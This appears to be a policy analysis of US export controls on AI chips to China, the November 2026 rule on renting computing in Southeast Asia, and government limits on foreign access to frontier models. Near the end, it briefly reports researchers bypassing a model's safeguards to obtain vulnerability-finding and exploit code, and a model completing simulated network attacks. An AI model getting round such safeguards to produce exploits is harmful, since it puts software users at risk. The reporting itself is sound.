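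The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the chips were part of the deal over magnets. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the ban "a negotiating chip", though he had told Congress in June that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths. The strategic reason Lutnick gave for the sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales.

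By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down, and Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

### H200s for a quarter of the revenue

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and that the government would take 25 per cent. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also falls within these limits. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as to American customers.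 The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing record. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that BIS had approved 879,868 chips by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals for four large companies drew the most criticism, because the Pentagon has put all four on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military:

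| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of its request | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 per cent | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | Since June 2026 |

McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for such companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But only Tencent, whose share was 17 per cent, was on the list when BIS approved the sales, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February and then withdrawn the list, so Commerce officials at least knew of its suspicions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed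 people, reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Few of the chips reached China at first. About ten companies had permission by May, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Sales then rose. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives Nvidia's revenue from H200s in China as $2.4 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre sales. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Their combined TPP would be well over a billion, more than Biden's rule would have let Poland import in three years.

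In mid-November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, including licensed ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms, and Congress was asking how Nvidia's chips reached China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Government policy stayed the same. According to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy and that he did not expect a change.

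### Inhibition, containment or trade bargaining

The controls of 2022 to 2024 fit inhibition, but also containment, because China is a rival. The H200 sales are harder to explain as either. A government trying to contain China has little reason to supply companies that its own defence department links to the Chinese army. Inhibition allows some sales, and the nearest nuclear precedent is the Cray that Reagan sold India in place of the faster model it wanted. The H200 is likewise an older model, sold on conditions. But American officials had only one computer to check in Delhi, and they cannot watch several hundred thousand chips in China.

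Trade bargaining better explains the timing of the H20 decisions. Washington banned the chip in the middle of a tariff war and allowed it again after a deal on magnets. In 2025 it thus relaxed a restriction to obtain trade concessions, whereas in the nuclear cases it had used trade to obtain restraint. For example, it threatened to withhold credits for South Korea's reactor to stop plans for a reprocessing plant.

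The government's share of the revenue does little to explain why Trump allowed the sale. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, about what the federal government collects in an hour. The fee may have mattered more because it let Trump answer critics by presenting the sale as a gain for taxpayers.

Bargaining does not explain everything either. Washington has not let Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips, nor has it relaxed the main controls on chipmaking machines. After the November summit, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The United States therefore still aims to stay ahead, though by less than Sullivan wanted, and Trump trades whatever he thinks it can give up without losing its lead. What he will trade changes over time. CNA's *Warm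 embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that he suggested Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years.

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would treat advanced chips more like weapons and let Congress block licences for China, and the Chip Security Act would require that the chips can be located after sale. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, argues that such laws would stop presidents from bargaining over the controls. The nuclear record is less encouraging, because the Pressler Amendment was meant to bind presidents in the same way, yet two of them certified Pakistan until the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

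### Evidence of effect

China has far less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of that total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own, so China's true share could be quite different.

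China's own production is also small. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts thought it would make about 800,000, largely from the dies that TSMC had illicitly supplied. McGuire calculates that even 800,000 would provide only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. He expects the share to fall to 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster, even though Huawei plans to make more chips each year. According to Huawei's published plans, its 950 chip, due in 2026, will have a TPP of about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for its predecessor, the 910C. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output understates Huawei's strength in its home market, where it has to supply only Chinese customers.

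Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips, but the amount is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would exceed Nvidia's legal H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who founded the research firm Decision Tree Research, says that Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars have reached China and that some are at military AI laboratories.

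Huang used to deny that smugglers were diverting chips to China. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks says that Huang accepted under oath, in a closed hearing on 1 December 2026, that some American AI chips had been diverted, but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. The Business Times article goes further and reports that Huang conceded Nvidia chips were diverted. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a buyer who would divert them.

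Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than these figures suggest. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The computing used in frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a developer seven months behind would be using a bit less than half as much as the leader. If each country's total computing determined its progress, a fivefold difference would mean a lag of about 13 months.

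The lag could be shorter because a Chinese company can put a larger share of its chips into one training run, use more efficient methods, rent computing abroad, or train its model on answers from an American one. Benchmark scores for each country's best models don't measure how many people that country can serve. An American company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of a model.

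### Do the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters say the controls give the United States time. To establish this, they would have to show that China would be closer to the frontier without the controls, and that the United States has used the delay for something, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Some Chinese testimony supports their case. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Allen also argues that the chips are especially valuable to China because it finds them so hard to reproduce.

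Huang argued the opposite in remarks to Congress, reported by Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He said a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, and that companies like Huawei would use a protected home market to become stronger abroad. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) also say that tougher curbs would speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. Nvidia would earn billions from the sales and Beijing wants the controls lifted, but these interests do not make the argument wrong.

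People who argue that the controls have backfired would need to show that Chinese chipmaking has advanced faster because of them, and that selling chips would slow it down. China created its first large state fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the first ban, much as French worries about IBM preceded the American refusal to sell France a computer. But the controls clearly changed demand. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chinese AI companies, which then had little reason to try Huawei's products, now have to.

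The ban on chips sends customers to Huawei, but the ban on chipmaking machines keeps it from serving all of them, because it can sell only what SMIC and a few other factories can make. So far the shortage of machines has mattered more than the extra demand. That would change if China learned to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had assembled a prototype, which had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted chips from it by 2028.

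DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that became more efficient because chips were scarce. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote their own low-level code to get around the slow data transfer between those chips. The restriction clearly prompted this work. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the first rule, so the model is also evidence of how much the early controls let through. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can use them on more and better chips.

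The best test of Huang's argument came in 2025 and 2026, when Washington allowed chip sales and Beijing discouraged them. His argument implies that American chips would weaken China's chipmakers. Beijing evidently agreed, since it otherwise had little reason to turn the chips away. This supports his economic reasoning but undermines the policy he bases on it, because Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that the Chinese government refuses to let in.

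In November 2026 Bessent attributed the H200's slow sales to "a paucity of orders" as China built its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* took this to mean that Chinese buyers were not very interested. But the licensing record suggests that Chinese companies did want the chips, though their government was less eager for them to have them. Nvidia and AMD would not have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without customers, and Alibaba alone was seeking about 950,000.

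### How Beijing has resisted

China has spent heavily on domestic replacements. In May 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two combined. In late 2025 the government reportedly told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and those in early construction to remove any foreign ones. This gives Huawei customers even when Washington is willing to allow sales of American chips.

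Beijing has also restricted exports of materials. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted fast memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China's strongest leverage is in rare earths, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export many goods containing even 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. Like the American foreign direct product rule, this rule covered goods made in other countries' factories.

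China's announcement came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its blacklist. When Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in South Korea at the end of that month, each agreed to suspend his new rule for a year. Commersant's *china to buy 17 bil in us farm products per year* reports that in May 2026 China promised to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths. The two governments have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027. Pakistan and India could survive American export controls but had no way to make Washington withdraw one.

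Companies subject to both American and Chinese rules can break one country's law by obeying the other's. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China's commerce ministry replied a week later that anyone who carried out the American measure, or helped to, might be violating China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions, which allows the government to seize assets and bar companies from doing business. China's threat mostly affects foreign companies with Chinese customers.

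### The September dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

While the dispute over chips continued, the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI. Biden's officials had held one such meeting with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), which also reports former officials' view that Washington would learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses from the talks. Officials held the first round in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

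During that visit the two governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The White House said its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, without saying what would count as one, and planned another exchange by November. These arrangements are closer to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

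Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS had issued its rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put it in writing.

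Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. He also called the United States and China the only leading countries in the field, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Neither the September agreement nor what the governments have disclosed about Shenzhen commits either side to withhold chips or models from third countries, the way Washington and Moscow agreed to withhold nuclear weapons from West Germany. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three signed a declaration promising a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the declaration modest and non-committal, but the declaration does name a goal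 that applies to other countries. The AI talks have produced no equivalent.

China has little reason to want a joint limit at present. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI, which spreads the technology and wins China customers whom American restrictions might otherwise keep. China would lose that advantage under a joint limit. The United States still acts alone. In the same briefing at which he promised guardrails with Xi, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. The ban would affect the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with which he had made deals the year before, and he did not say China had agreed to it.

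## Southeast Asia: controls on third countries

American law barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but for years they could rent the same chips in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of these chips served local customers or American cloud companies, and others served Chinese companies.

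Renting chips abroad works well for training a model. A company in Hangzhou can send its data to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, train the model there for several weeks, and copy the finished weights home as a file, without the chips entering China.

It is hard to say how much computing Chinese companies rent this way. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing counts machines by location, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that in late November Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose this information, and most had promised their clients confidentiality.

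### What the November rule requires

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule meant to end this arrangement. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also negotiates with China on trade.

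The rule's own text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November. News reports disagreed about the effective date, and Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) gave it as 90 days after publication in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal. The 90 days apply to data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts their deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that they must have a licence by then, not just have applied for one.

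The first of the rule's two main parts now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass the chips on illegally. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

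Second, a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social media do, but not anything that generates text, images or software.

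The two parts overlap, so it helps to look at particular cases:

| Case | Licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H200s to Johor for its own use | Yes |
| An American company imports H200s to Johor and has no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report monthly |
| The American company then gives Alibaba 1,000 of them to train a language model | Yes |
| A German operator gives Alibaba 1,000 H200s in Frankfurt for the same purpose | Yes |
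| A Chinese shopping site rents 1,000 H200s in Frankfurt only to recommend products | No, if BIS receives the required information |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s in Virginia | No |

The exception for recommendation systems will be hard to police. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses such systems to choose videos and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. American officials had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they let France's atomic energy commission buy a large computer for civilian work but not for weapons.

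### How 12 million TPP becomes 758 chips

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator can give Chinese companies access to up to 757 of them without a licence. The 758th would take the total over the limit of 12,000,000. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five racks of 72.

This is a low limit. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres larger than 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt at full power, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting a similar cluster abroad would far exceed the limit.

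An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up computing across linked data centres that share their workload. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the text leaves open whether an operator must also add up the chips used by separate Chinese customers. If BIS counts each customer separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies.

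A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work for running a finished model, though, because each group of chips can answer different users. The rule therefore restricts training more than use, which fits its stated purpose of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

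### Customers' customers, and a claim about the past

BIS leaves much of the enforcement to companies. A chip seller has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the seller must assume it needs a licence unless it resolves the doubt. The restriction also covers a data centre whose customer is, for example, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one.

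BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that this phrase always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing remotely, and advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Garekar, by contrast, writes that renting computing to Chinese companies was not illegal until 16 November. Operators had good reason to believe this, since the 2023 rule did not mention remote services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, but BIS can still use a doubtful claim to put pressure on an operator that does not want to go to court.

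BIS was more lenient about future rentals than about sales. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that officials will by default refuse licenses to sell most advanced chips to China, but will consider applications to rent computing to Chinese companies case by case, even for chips that China can't buy. This makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a customer who rents chips but not one who has bought them. However, cutting off access does not recover the weights of a model the customer has already trained.

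### Megaspeed

These arrangements drew attention because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres in the region. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. The alleged sum is more than three times what Nvidia earned from H200 sales in China in the quarter to October 2026.

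Chips "passed to Chinese companies" could be operated for them outside China or shipped to China. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Whether that arrangement was legal depends partly on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would be smuggling under any reading.

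Some evidence from Indonesia raises the second possibility. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found unused server racks with the AI chips missing, which suggests the chips were never installed there but does not show where they went. On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. Five days later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had received no evidence of this and added, "We cannot simply accuse," according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

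A site visit can show whether chips are missing but not who is using them, so BIS also wants customer records. Investigators in different countries need each other's help too. While Washington was demanding stricter enforcement from Singapore, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the American Justice Department and FBI had done little to assist its investigations, especially of Super Micro, an American server maker. Singapore is examining possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and Super Micro is also under scrutiny in the United States.

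### Whom the exemption serves

Garekar expects the exemption to create two tiers of companies in Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips there without a licence, while local companies and other foreign ones must apply. Licensing delays matter because chips lose much of their value within a few years, and customers who can't get computing from a local operator can rent it from Microsoft.

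There is a security case for the exemption. An American parent company has to answer to American courts and has a lot to lose from smuggling, and the monthly reports show BIS where the company's chips are. The limit on serving Chinese customers abroad also still applies to American companies under the exemption.

But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor measure of how well it protects its chips. Biden's Diffusion Rule required even American companies to meet demanding security standards to build data centres abroad under a universal authorisation. The new exemption mainly requires companies to file reports, so a small American start-up can qualify while Singapore's largest telecoms company can't. BIS could have exempted particular Singaporean or Malaysian companies after checking them, as it already does for some buyers in the United Arab Emirates.

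The rule also doesn't cover the United States. A Chinese company that can't rent a large cluster in Johor may still be able to rent one in Virginia, because chips installed there have not left the country. American officials can more easily watch a data centre on their own soil, but a model trained there is just as useful to its Chinese owner. The exemption therefore serves both security and American business, but favours American firms more than security requires. The exemption would be much less valuable if Trump carried out his threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

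Another part of the rule affects countries that want to design their own chips. BIS presumes that most advanced processors made in foreign factories are restricted AI chips unless the maker can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from one of the five countries. This could affect Malaysia, which had agreed in 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. The measure is closer to inhibition than the data centre licences are, because it can hold back a country's own industry. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use factories in third countries, and one reason may be that a Chinese company could order chips through a Malaysian designer.

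### What the governments did

Singapore responded carefully on the day BIS released the rule. Two ministries said they were studying it, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They promised to act against companies that broke Singapore's own laws, but did not offer to carry out checks for Washington. They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their connection with it to evade other countries' export controls.

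Johari said on 18 November that data centres in Malaysia should follow the American rule, which he thought would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements. It had not issued a formal notice by 24 November because it was still waiting for that explanation. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported the same day that Malaysia was also preparing an advisory for operators after Washington had targeted entities in the country.

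Malaysia had started to tighten its own rules before the American announcement. In July 2025 it introduced requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Four days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia was also considering a law to monitor data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, but American export controls would determine which chips they must declare, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) explains. The bill is not due in Parliament until 2027.

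Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to become a hub for moving chips to China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment.

### Why they did not resist

These governments had little to gain from refusing. American export law applies directly to whoever sells or holds the chips, so BIS can punish a company in Johor without Malaysia's consent. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as tougher licensing and restrictions on their exports to the United States. The United States is one of the largest export markets for all four Southeast Asian countries, so even a vague threat is serious.

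Southeast Asian countries also have no ready substitute for American chips. When Washington wanted Vietnam to renounce uranium enrichment in 2014, Vietnam could buy reactors from Japan or Russia instead, and Washington settled for less. Huawei can't yet supply enough AI chips for China, let alone the region. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later.

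The rule also spared much of what these governments wanted to protect. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and American companies, which are behind many of the largest projects, can still import chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, expects delays to some projects but no fundamental change in demand. Garekar's warning that the rule could end the region's boom seems too strong, unless American companies stop building there.

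Southeast Asian governments have long feared that the United States and China would force them to choose sides. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, wrote in 2020 that Asian countries did not want to make that choice. Under the November rule, governments can still trade with China and welcome Chinese investors. But data-centre operators face something like that choice, since those that rely on Nvidia chips now need American permission to keep a large Chinese customer.

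So far, the governments have complied mostly by promising to study the rule, inform companies and tighten supervision. It will take longer to see whether they carry out inspections or prosecute anyone. A government can endorse the rule to avoid a quarrel with Washington, then enforce it slowly to avoid one with Beijing.

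## Access to frontier models and the response of allies

Companies and ministries in a country that can't train a frontier model can still use one by sending requests to an American developer's servers, where the weights stay. Developers used to decide which foreigners could be customers, but in 2026 the American government began to take part in those decisions. On 12 June it barred all foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, and by September it had asked developers to keep new models from British government testers. It had reversed both decisions by mid-October.

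### Safety limits and national limits

Many limits on frontier models apply regardless of nationality. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes suspicious cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would open the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. These limits withhold a dangerous function from Americans as well as foreigners, so they don't resemble inhibition.

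A limit on access to AI models resembles nuclear inhibition when it applies to other countries. A government can bar foreigners from using a model, or it can stop developers from sending the weights abroad, as Biden's Diffusion Rule would have done for the most advanced closed models. If only the weights were restricted, a bank in Frankfurt could still use the model through American servers but could not run its own copy. A ban on foreign users would prevent the bank from doing either.

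Restricting access to a model for safety reasons can also restrict it by nationality, because a developer that limits the model to approved organisations may approve mostly those from its own country.

### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could also use it. In AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

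Allied officials accepted the reason for the limit but wanted access. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic on Bloomberg Television for holding Mythos back. That month Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, asked that all institutions get the model, to keep competition fair, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*. In early May the EU's finance ministers also pressed for European companies to get access, as Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ* reports. American banks could already use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, while most European banks did not yet have access.

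Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, but the White House objected. The two reasons given in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* do not concern foreigners in particular. Officials worried about security, and some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use.

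At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model. The two sides were still settling the terms, including how much of the EU's systems the company could see, when Washington intervened.

### The order of 12 June

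On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

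The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

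Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone could download. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the order withheld very little from foreigners.

A ban by nationality is also a strange response to a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the fault as easily as a foreign one. The most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department already had export controls it could use, while Washington had no licensing system that would let it order a company to withdraw a model at home. The order treated allies the same as rivals, as inhibition would, but that may reflect the law officials used more than any wish to hold allies back.

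The way the order ended supports this reading. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

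On 26 June Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic discussed them with the government.

Washington was also restricting Americans' access to models that month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 partners, and the government approved each by name, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that officials lifted the limits in July after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Officials evidently wanted to check powerful cyber models before their wide release. The June order differed from these limits because it singled out foreigners.

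### British and European testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations received it, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. In a letter that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

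*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The reason given was that "they're American companies". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says this request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Anthropic had not explained its decision. AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so if the request already applied then, OpenAI had not followed it.

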